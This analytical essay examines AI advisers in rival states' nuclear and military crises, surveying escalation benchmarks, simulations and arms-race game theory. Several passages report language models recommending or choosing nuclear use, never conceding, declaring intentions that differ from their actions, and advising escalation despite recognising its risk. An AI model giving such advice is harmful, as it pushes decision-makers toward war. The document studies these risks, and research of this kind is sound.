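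Before President Trump met President Xi in May 2026, CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* called Chinese models especially worrying. It cited a follow-up study of nuclear decisions, then under review, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time. In the same study, DeepSeek and Qwen were significantly more likely than other models to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons.

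*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which the same team published in August, doesn't support this. It tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, on 151 scenarios. Google's Gemini chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, and no two models differed significantly on whether states should acquire nuclear weapons. The models or questions may have changed between the two versions, but the earlier warning now looks overstated.

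The models differed a great deal on escalation. Jensen and colleagues compared every pair, and 27 of the 28 differed significantly. The share of answers involving the threat or use of nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. An adviser's country of origin apparently does little to predict how aggressive its advice will be.

The answers also varied between runs. Each model answered every question five times, with the options reordered each time, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. Two governments using the same model could therefore get different advice on the same question. This makes a shared mistake less likely in any one crisis, but it also makes each adviser less reliable.

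These benchmarks have no correct answers, so they measure the models' leanings rather than their errors. A threat that looks reckless in one scenario may be sensible deterrence in another. The 2025 benchmark also tested the models only in English, which Chinese officials would presumably not use with their advisers.

CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models in its benchmark recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. If Washington and Beijing both relied on these models, American officials would get the more aggressive advice. If the same bias also affected forecasts, which the benchmark didn't test, it would mislead the two governments in opposite directions, giving Chinese officials too many warnings of an American attack and American officials too few warnings of a Chinese one.

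An older experiment found a more general tendency to escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, let language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each simulation used one of five models for all eight nations. The models escalated even when the simulation began without a conflict. They built up their armed forces and, in rare cases, launched nuclear weapons. None moved significantly towards de-escalation over the 14 days.

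The models still varied widely in how much they escalated. With no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 had an average escalation score of 20.9, compared with 4.8 for Claude 2. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the tendency to escalate comes from the models' training text, since scholars of international relations seem to write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, but they didn't test this. They also never mixed models within a simulation, so the experiment can't show whether different models would have restrained one another. These models date from 2023 or earlier and acted without human supervision, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The reluctance to back down may have lasted, though, since no model made a concession in a later simulation by Kenneth Payne, which Jensen and colleagues summarise.

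### How an AI failure can lead to escalation

A failure in one state's system can be dangerous even if the rival's works perfectly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined such failures in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023) and described three routes to escalation:

- **Accidental escalation.** A state uses AI in an attack, or interferes with the rival's AI, and the systems fail in ways that nobody foresaw. The damage spreads further than the attacker intended.
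- **Inadvertent escalation.** An insecure, badly trained or misused system gives officials bad information, and they act on it.
- **Deliberate escalation.** A state discovers that someone has compromised one of its AI systems. It no longer trusts that its most important capabilities will work or survive an attack, and if war seems near, it may decide to strike first.

Correlated errors matter most for inadvertent escalation, the kind that false warnings cause. Doubt about the system can lead a state to escalate deliberately even without bad advice. Similar models could still make deliberate escalation more likely. If both states' advisers have the same security flaw, a state that finds it in its own system learns how to attack the rival's, and may fear that the rival has found it too.

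CSET also describes a dilemma in which officials want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but relying on it makes them unsure whether the AI itself has failed. An official who receives an estimate that an attack is 70% likely has to judge both the evidence behind it and the chance that the system is malfunctioning. This added uncertainty remains when a rival adopts an adviser too, and it may grow, since each government must then also consider whether the other is acting on a faulty warning.

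CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and leaving others, such as what an adversary intends, to human judgement. AI advisers would then not be asked the kind of question in the false-warning example. CSET also recommends that senior officials help test the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise a failure. Human analysts would still sometimes misjudge a rival's intentions, but if Spiro's range for human forecasters is roughly right, two human staffs would be less likely than two language models to make the same mistakes.

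The added uncertainty could also make governments more careful. Horowitz (2026) argues that predictions of AI-driven nuclear escalation depend on very pessimistic assumptions about how states will respond to uncertainty. Leaders who see the risks might instead be more cautious about relying on algorithms in areas such as early warning. That seems plausible for nuclear warning, where the danger is obvious. Such caution is less likely with the routine briefings that shape how officials see a rival before a crisis, because a biased summary can influence them without any obvious failure.

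## Whether use by both sides shortens crises or makes them escalate

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz retells the incident in *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* because Petrov trusted his own judgement over the machine's. Many writers fear that once rival states both have AI advisers, officials will have too little time to question a warning as he did. That fear combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

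- AI advisers speed up analysis.
- Faster analysis leads governments to decide faster.
- When both sides decide faster, they have less time to correct mistakes.

### Faster analysis and faster decisions

The claim that AI speeds up analysis is the easiest to accept. A US Navy program reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes, and language models can quickly summarise long reports.

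Whether faster analysis also speeds up decisions depends on what else takes time. If a government spends two hours on analysis and eight on discussion, an adviser that did the analysis instantly would shorten the process by only a fifth. It might also lengthen the discussion, as Chivvis and Kavanagh warned. In the George Mason University game about Taiwan, Jaffer and Jones found that the AI council produced a long list of recommendations every turn, covering nearly every angle of the crisis, while the human council focused on the few issues it thought most pressing.

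A government can also use the time it saves to think. Horowitz gives early warning as an example. Suppose a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and staff need 10 minutes to confirm the launch. An adviser that confirms it in 2 minutes leaves the leader 18 minutes to decide instead of 10. Horowitz expects this to reduce the pressure for a hasty response and allow more slow, deliberate thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 2, in place of quick intuition. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* suggests that before a crisis, leaders could use such time to explore with AI where escalation tends to run out of control and where they could contain it.

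In the missile example, the flight time sets the deadline, and the rival's adviser can't change it. But most deadlines in a crisis depend on how soon each government thinks the other will act.

### How one side's speed becomes the other's deadline

In an interview for Keating (2026), *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation researcher at the Middlebury Institute, described a scenario in which the United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. An AI battle-management system then switches the task to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The switch makes good operational sense, but it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. The system in Herzog's scenario assigns weapons, but an AI adviser could recommend the same switch and a busy commander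 could approve it.

AI advisers leave a government less time to check its conclusions only if they shorten the expected deadline by more than they shorten the analysis. Suppose two rival governments each need six hours for analysis and expect the other to act after ten hours, which leaves four hours for checking. Advisers then cut the analysis to one hour. If each government still expects the other to act after ten hours, it has nine hours for checking. If it expects action after five hours, it still has four, and if it expects action after three hours, it has only two.

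A desire to act first could lead both sides to cut their decision time until they have time only for analysis and none for checking it. Suppose analysis takes six hours without advisers and one hour with them, and each side plans to decide an hour before it expects the other to. A expects B to act after ten hours and plans for nine. B anticipates this and plans for eight, so A plans for seven, and so on. This process stops at six hours without advisers but can continue down to one hour with them. If neither side cares about acting first, the process never begins, and the advisers give both governments more time to think.

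The total time before a decision matters as well as the hours spent checking, since some mistakes come to light only with time. A satellite makes another pass, an ambassador calls back, or an exercise ends and the troops go home. Suppose that a false alarm has a 20% chance of being exposed in each hour, and that good advisers double this to 40%. The table uses these invented rates to show how often the error would remain undiscovered when the decision is made.

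| Hours before the decision | Error still undiscovered without advisers | Error still undiscovered with advisers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |

Officials still catch more errors than before if advisers shorten the crisis from ten hours to five, but far fewer if advisers shorten it to two. They catch the same number as before if it lasts about 4.4 hours. The calculation also assumes that the advisers didn't cause the false alarm.

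### Why an even balance can still be unstable

Suppose two states have 100 missile launchers each, and either could destroy 20 of the other's in a surprise attack. Whoever struck first would lead by 100 to 80. Now suppose both adopt AI that helps them find and strike targets faster, so that either could destroy 60. Whoever struck first would then lead by 100 to 40. Neither state has gained strength relative to the other, but both have a stronger incentive to strike first.

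In Fearon's $100 example, the two states are equally strong, but an advantage from attacking first narrows the range of peaceful deals both would accept, and a large enough advantage eliminates it. If the side that attacks first wins 55% of the time, each side demands at least $35, which leaves $30 to bargain over. At 65%, each demands at least $45, which leaves $10. Above 70%, no split satisfies both.

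Prediction can also strengthen the incentive. White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, contrasts two ideas of decision advantage. In the older one, from the American strategist John Boyd, a commander wins by completing a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting faster than the opponent. White argues that with predictive AI, a commander wins by forecasting the opponent's move and acting before it happens. A forecast of an 80% chance of an attack tomorrow gives a government a reason to attack today. If the rival's AI adviser detects the preparations, it can accurately report that its own government is in danger.

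White's main concern is what he calls a predict-act system, which acts automatically once its confidence passes a preset level. He fears that two such systems could start a war within seconds, much as trading algorithms caused a sudden crash on the American stock market in 2010. An AI adviser, by contrast, leaves the decision to humans, who can ask what else might explain the rival's behaviour, though a high confidence score may discourage them from asking.

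The incentive to strike first is probably much weaker for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. An attacker has to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons, because a handful of surviving missiles could devastate the attacker's own cities. If each of 100 launchers independently has a 95% chance of being destroyed, the attacker has only about a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance is only about 37%. Horowitz also points out that a mobile launcher, once located, may move before a weapon arrives. He doubts that sensors and underwater drones will expose missile submarines.

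But partial success is worth much more in a conventional attack than in a nuclear one. A state gains a great deal by destroying half of its rival's aircraft on the ground. AI that helps both sides find airfields, ships and headquarters could therefore make starting a conventional war more tempting, even while nuclear deterrence holds. Horowitz notes that conventional and nuclear war are hard to keep separate where the same command systems control both kinds of forces.

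A one-sided AI advantage also has dangers. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that if the United States became so much better than China at integrating AI that it could quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would come under pressure to use nuclear weapons immediately. If China caught up, that pressure would ease, but the danger from both sides being able to strike first could increase.

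### Time, uncertainty and confidence

Horowitz argues that pessimists and optimists about AI and nuclear stability could both be right at different times. The effect depends on how far people's confidence in a system matches how well it works, and he describes three stages:

- **Automation bias.** People trust a new system more than it deserves. They overlook its errors and leave judgements to it that they should make themselves.
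- **Trust gap.** After accidents or disappointments, people trust the system less than it deserves, even though it has improved.
- **Calibration.** With experience, people learn roughly when to rely on it.

He thinks the risk to stability is greatest when people show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. He cites older experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick that show why an advisory system can do harm even if a human makes the final decision. People using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

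The trust gap can also be dangerous. If an AI adviser correctly identifies a warning as false, but officials ignore the adviser because an earlier model embarrassed them, they gain no time from it. However, Horowitz thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in detecting missile attacks, since it guards against automation bias.

Two states that adopt advisers at about the same time might become overconfident together. Frequent upgrades, which the Pentagon's 30-day rule encourages, could make this worse, because a staff that learns the weaknesses of one model may have to start again with the next.

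Horowitz also expects a state's choices to depend on how confident it is that enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate. A confident state has less reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed. A state that fears losing its forces or its leaders at the start of a war may consider risky measures, such as launching as soon as it detects an attack or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted by automation than the United States. On this view, two states with equally good advisers could use them very differently.

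This theory has little evidence behind it so far. Horowitz says it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, because militaries are only beginning to use it for such purposes. His argument also covers all military uses of AI, including surveillance, early warning and unmanned weapons, so only part of it applies to advisers.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

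The most detailed simulation with AI on both sides is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In each game, two language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

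On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protests and conventional attacks to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave the models descriptions of the options but not the numbers used to rank them.

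In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three escalation levels.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or above | Strategic nuclear threat or above | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
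| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because Payne counted every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of the options above that level are threats rather than attacks. A threat against the enemy's cities would therefore count as tactical use even if the model hadn't fired anything.

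Accidents also caused some of the worst outcomes. Payne gave actions at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident escalated a lesser option it had chosen.

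Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model used any of them in any game. Models did sometimes reduce the violence. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they picked 45 times, or in about 7% of their choices. After a model crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, its opponent de-escalated less than one time in five.

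#### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a fixed deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the threshold every time. A gap that large in nuclear use would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

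In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude interpreted this as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

Payne tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of one from the other. The games without a deadline were about the loyalty of allies or a rising power challenging a declining one. In one scenario with a deadline, the enemy might launch a massive nuclear attack within hours, and whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders. A model might well act more aggressively in those scenarios even with unlimited time. Payne mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike scenario when he didn't enforce the deadline. Those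 rounds are better evidence that deadlines matter, but they apparently aren't among the 21 games.

The other two models barely responded. Claude's average level of escalation rose from 187 to 198 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, while GPT-5.2's rose from 78 to 200. A government that tested an adviser only in slow-moving crises might therefore misjudge how it would behave in an urgent one, but this doesn't seem true of every model.

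Each turn also had the same steps with or without a deadline, so the models didn't have less time to think. With a deadline, a losing side knew it would soon run out of turns. The games therefore show how one model reacted to imminent defeat, but they don't test whether hurried decisions are worse.

#### Models against their own copies

The three games between identical models had very different results, though one might expect two rival states using the same model to understand each other better. Claude against Claude reached the nuclear part of the ladder on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Gemini against Gemini reached it on turn 1 and ended on turn 9. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

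Payne concludes from the Claude game that credibility can speed up a conflict. Each side believed the other's threats, and both escalated instead of backing down. One game is weak evidence for this, especially since the three pairs played different scenarios. But it does show that having the same model on both sides doesn't guarantee restraint or escalation.

### Whether the models or the rules caused the escalation

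Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action each turn usually gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded while its opponent fought on would lose territory. Even an all-out nuclear attack could win if the opponent didn't launch one on the same turn. The models couldn't see the scoring numbers, but they could see how territory changed after each turn, so it isn't surprising that they never conceded anything.

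In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got quite different results with different rules. They had AI players manage a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let them write their own moves and set their own goals. The crisis ended without war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. In a third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

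They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game assigns rather than from the models' tendencies. They ran each version only a few times and changed more than one feature of Payne's design, so they can't say which change mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it is assigned goals and whether it must choose from a fixed list of moves.

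A staff that asks its AI adviser how to win a confrontation may get much more aggressive advice than one that asks how to end it on acceptable terms. The danger would probably be greatest if both rival staffs asked how to win.

League and Dawson also noticed that models sometimes repeat history instead of responding to the situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a leader in a Cold War setting might likewise draw on Cold War writing about nuclear threats. Payne replies to this objection that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting. Those differences show that the setting didn't determine everything, but the setting could still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons.

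Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, took a less formal approach in *AI as Strategist* (2026). He gave strategic scenarios to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them respond to one another's moves, and then discussed the exercises with them. He concluded that models could end up in a spiral of moves and countermoves even when they recognized the risk of escalation. He imagines AI systems trading dozens of moves a day in search of an advantage, with leaders afraid that they would fall behind if they stepped in.

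Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal because he used only a few models and scenarios. He also describes a radical future in which models do most of the strategy-making, and he thinks leaders may never hand over that much control. His trials support the narrower concern that a model can identify the danger of escalation and still recommend the next step towards it. A person who asked for advice one move at a time might not notice where the moves were leading.

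In both Payne's and Mazarr's exercises, the models made the decisions instead of advising humans, so no human could reject a recommendation, ask for a milder option or telephone the other side. Simulations without humans can't measure the danger described in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, which argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, and that the real risk is AI making humans more likely to choose war.

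### Games with human players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which human players controlled forces that included autonomous systems. The players signalled resolve by changing how much freedom those systems had. Wong and colleagues found that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation, and they expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict down.

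This is some of the most direct evidence that speed itself can cause escalation, but it comes from one exploratory game in which the fast-moving systems could act without human approval. An AI adviser has to wait for a human to decide, though this difference shrinks as commanders approve more recommendations without examining them.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has run a series of games about AI and crises between the United States and China. Keating took part in one in 2025, on a team playing senior Chinese military leaders. The team had to decide whether to switch on a system that would coordinate the defences of a naval force near Taiwan. The system could tell friend from foe, work out the best course of action and open fire. It had been 95% accurate in tests.

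The team switched the system on but required a human to give the final order to fire. The system then malfunctioned and killed American personnel, and the crisis worsened. The malfunction was scripted, so it isn't evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a human in control, however dangerous the crisis became and despite assurances that the system was reliable. That counts against the idea that pressure for speed quickly leads people to give up control, although the players made their choices with no lives at stake.

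Keating's article is journalism, and Schneider doesn't appear to have published full results from this game. The Hoover Institution says a panel she moderated in October 2025 discussed how AI might both stabilise and escalate crises between the two countries.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier comparison by Schneider and her colleagues, gave national security experts and language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Here too, the models took the experts' place instead of advising them. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models it tested are now old. Keating reports that Schneider has seen results similar to Payne's when popular chatbots play her games, but also that other researchers have got less escalatory options by changing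 the prompts.

### What direct evidence exists

None of the three claims has direct evidence from cases where human leaders on both sides had AI advisers. Good evidence shows that AI can speed up some kinds of analysis for one side's staff. American officials also say that it sped up targeting in the campaign against Iran, which suggests that faster analysis can lead to faster decisions in military operations, but they haven't shown that it sped up decisions by presidents or prime ministers. The claim that leaders have too little time to correct mistakes when both sides move faster is based on reasoning, games in which machines could act on their own, and simulations without humans. The CSIS games don't provide direct evidence either, because their players had no AI advisers of their own.

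The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) calls the effect of advisory AI on nuclear crises a new methodological challenge, partly because the systems are classified and many of them don't exist yet. Researchers could still test the basic mechanism with commercial models by putting two human teams in a simulated crisis, with AI advisers on both sides, one side or neither. They could plant a false warning and record how long each team took to act and whether it caught the error before acting.

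Such an experiment would have to be large. If teams without advisers caught the planted error 80% of the time and teams with them caught it 60% of the time, researchers would need about 80 independent results in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The CSIS study had 29 players in total.

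## Whether cancelling gains make racing worse or mutual limits easier

If the gains from AI advisers cancel, two rival states can give up their advisers together without either falling behind, but a state that gives them up alone still falls behind. Cancellation therefore makes mutual limits easier to accept, but not unilateral ones. This difference grows as advisers improve, because a state without them falls further behind a rival that has them.

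### Why a state would refuse to disarm alone

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, rejected "unilateral disarmament" in September 2026 while conceding that any new technology has risks, according to MeriTalk. He also said that the American technology sector was ahead of China's and would stay ahead, but his objection would apply equally if the two countries were level.

Restraint by one side may also discourage the other from following. If A gives up its advisers, B gains an edge that it would lose by doing the same, and A has nothing left to offer. A government that wants a mutual limit therefore has a reason to keep its advisers until the rival agrees to terms. In the meantime, however, its officials may come to depend on the advisers and no longer want to trade them away.

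Stanley's objection doesn't apply to every proposal under discussion that day. The bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced would bind only the United States, but Sanders had also called on Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, which would bind both countries.

Some one-sided limits aren't disarmament either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recommends that the United States work on AI safety both by itself and with others. The paper is about the race to build superintelligence, but the same could be true of advisers. Suppose A tests its advisers more thoroughly, and this lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 2.5% when both states have them. Each state's payoff then rises by 1.5, even though B has done nothing. A comes out ahead as long as the delay from testing doesn't reduce its multiplier from 1.5 to below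 about 1.41.

### When states value their lead over a rival

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a different model of rivalry. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) They measure a state's security as

m − ψ × n

where m is the state's own AI capability, n is its rival's, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) is how much the rival's capability counts against it. They conclude that a state that pauses alone to improve safety loses security if its rival keeps going.

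The formula also shows how much security a state loses by holding back, either together with its rival or alone. Suppose each state can raise its capability by 1. If both do so, each state's security changes by 1 − ψ, so that is what each gives up if both hold back. This is 0.8 when ψ is 0.2, and zero when ψ is 1, because the gains then cancel completely. If the rival goes ahead anyway, a state's security changes by 1 − ψ if it matches the rival and by −ψ if it holds back. Holding back alone therefore leaves it worse off by 1, whatever ψ is.

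Catalini and colleagues describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which states cut alignment to a bare minimum to gain speed. But their security formula contains only capabilities, so unless ψ is above 1, there is a dilemma only if racing also does some harm. Suppose each state that races imposes a cost c on both. Each still prefers to race if c is below 1, but both would do better to hold back together if ψ + 2c is more than 1. With ψ at 0.5, c would have to exceed 0.25. With complete cancellation (ψ = 1), any cost is enough. Cancellation therefore means that more races leave both sides worse off, but it gives neither side a reason to stop first.

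A state may also treat c as smaller than it is. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments put the danger of defeat by a rival ahead of the danger of misaligned AI because defeat is the more immediate threat. The same seems likely for AI advisers. A staff notices at once if it receives slower advice than its opponent, but it may not learn for years that its adviser exaggerates threats.

None of this means that a race must keep accelerating. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a cyber contest in which an attacker and a defender both invest in AI. The chance that an attack succeeds is

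q × h / (q × h + (1 − q) × (1 + e))

where q is the chance before either side uses AI, h is how much AI strengthens the attack, and e is the extra protection from the defender's AI. Suppose q is 50%. If only the defender invests and e is 1, the chance falls to 33%. The attacker then invests as well, which raises h from 1 to 1.5 and also halves e, because the attacker learns to evade the defender's tools. The chance is back at 50%, and both sides have paid for AI.

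In Bono's model, the more the defender relies on AI, the more the attacker gains by learning to fool it, so the defender's own spending helps provoke the attacker's response. Under fairly mild conditions, though, the race settles at a steady level instead of growing without limit. That level is high if the defender's AI is easy to fool. Something similar could happen with AI advisers. If a government relies heavily on one, its rival has more reason to learn how to deceive it, but at some point further deception may not be worth the effort.

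### How the stakes change the game

The original payoff example is a prisoner's dilemma partly because each state would lose only 300 in a disaster, three times what it could win. With different stakes, the same advisers would create a different game, and an agreement would have to serve a different purpose.

| Assumptions | Neither adopts | Adopts alone | Holds back alone | Both adopt | Best choice for each state |
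|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster costs 300 | 47 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 41 | Adopt, whatever the rival does |
| Disaster costs 1,000 | 40 | 45 | 25 | 20 | Adopt only if the rival doesn't |
| Disaster costs 1,000, and adoption by one state alone raises its chance to 2.5% | 40 | 35 | 15 | 20 | Do what it expects the rival to do |
| Disaster costs 3,000 | 20 | 15 | −5 | −40 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

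At a cost of 300, an agreement needs enforcement, and each state can enforce it by threatening to readopt AI advisers if the other cheats. A state that cheats then gains 8.5 in the current dispute and loses 6 in every later one. If the chance of another dispute is always the same, cheating brings no net gain as long as that chance is at least about 59%. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one extra dispute, the chance must be at least about 77%. Governments can readopt AI advisers quickly, which makes the threat easier to carry out but also makes it easier to break the agreement in the middle of a crisis, when a government may not care much about later disputes.

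If a disaster means a loss of 1,000, the game resembles chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A state does best by adopting alone, but if its rival already has advisers, it prefers to hold back, which gives it 25 rather than the 20 it would get by adopting. Each state therefore has a reason to adopt first and make the decision look irreversible. The resulting race could be fast and careless even if both governments know that the gains would cancel. If neither knows what the other will do, the balanced strategy is for each to adopt with 50% probability. Both then adopt a quarter of the time, and each gets 32.5 on average.

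In this game, the states most need to coordinate so that they don't both adopt. They could each use advisers in a different field, which would give them 35 each on average if the fields mattered equally. If both held back, each would get 40, but either could gain 5 by cheating. The threat to readopt would be less believable than before, because a state that carried it out would reduce its own payoff from 25 to 20.

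Stanley's objection fails here, at least within a single dispute. Once the rival has AI advisers, a government that gives up its own reduces the danger by more than it reduces its chance of prevailing. It might still refuse to give them up, because the rival would get 45 and could expect the same concession next time.

The third game arises if one-sided adoption is especially dangerous. That is plausible if, as James Acton fears, a state that has fallen far behind might use nuclear weapons early. A state then does better by holding back if its rival holds back and by adopting if its rival adopts. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Neither state gains by cheating on a mutual limit, so they need reassurance that the other will hold back rather than enforcement. With these numbers, each will hold back if it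 thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so.

Official talk of a race could undermine restraint in a stag hunt, because it makes the other side less confident that its rival will hold back. Rendall and colleagues write that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, while Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. If Chinese officials put the chance of American restraint at 55% and such statements lowered their estimate to 45%, they would switch from holding back to adopting, even though neither country's interests had changed.

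With everything else as in the original example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken when the loss from a disaster exceeds about 667. Above 2,000, a state does better by holding back even if it could be the only adopter, so no agreement is needed. The loss from a nuclear war would presumably be far more than 2,000 on a scale where winning the dispute is worth 100. But governments seldom think they are choosing between a strait and a nuclear war. They disagree about how much an adviser adds to the danger, and a government that thinks it adds nothing will adopt one however large the loss from a disaster would be.

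### The race for speed in financial markets

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, and economists have measured their race for speed in unusual detail. The main study, *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015), examines a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York whose prices both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price moves in one city, the price in the other is briefly out of date. The first trader to notice can buy at the old price and sell at the new one for a nearly certain profit.

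In 2005 such an opportunity typically lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and by 2011 it lasted 7. The typical profit on each trade barely changed in that time, and the number of opportunities depended mainly on how much the market was moving. The opportunities in this one pair of investments were worth roughly $75 million a year. Competition hadn't used up the profits, but traders had to be faster to get them.

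The race for trading speed was expensive and close to a pure Red Queen dynamic. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes the investments as considerable and mentions a privately built project from 2010. This fibre-optic cable ran almost straight between Chicago and New York, cost about $300 million, and cut the round trip for a signal from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years microwave links had cut it to just over 8, and traders who had paid to use the cable were slow again.

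Budish and colleagues explain why equal speed doesn't solve the problem. A firm that posts standing offers to buy and sell has to cancel them when the price moves, before someone else accepts them at the old price. If ten equally fast firms react to the same news, one is trying to cancel its offer and the other nine are trying to accept it, so the firm cancels in time only one time in ten. It protects itself by offering worse prices, which ordinary investors pay. In their model, firms spend as much on speed as the race is worth, and all of them would do better if none had invested in it.

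Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, to see who lost as well as who won. Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had about one race per minute, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. Each race was worth very little, but the researchers estimated the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also estimated that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, measured by what investors lose to the gap between buying and selling prices.

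Budish and colleagues would change the rules of trading rather than ban fast computers. Exchanges now process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. They would instead collect orders and hold an auction at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Today, a trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster than everyone else wins every race. With the auctions, that advantage would matter only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, or one time in a thousand. When several traders react in time, they would have to compete by offering a better price. A 2013 draft of the paper used a one-second interval as its example, which would reduce the advantage to one time in ten thousand but make everyone wait longer.

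The equivalent for AI advisers would be an agreed delay. Suppose A's staff needs one hour to reach a recommendation and B's needs two. If either may move its forces as soon as it is ready, A has an hour's head start. If both have promised to give 12 hours' notice of any major deployment, B's staff finishes an hour after A announces its move, which leaves B 11 hours to respond, so A gains much less from being faster. An agreed delay is probably the most useful idea from the trading case, because a government could accept it without believing that its advisers are dangerous.

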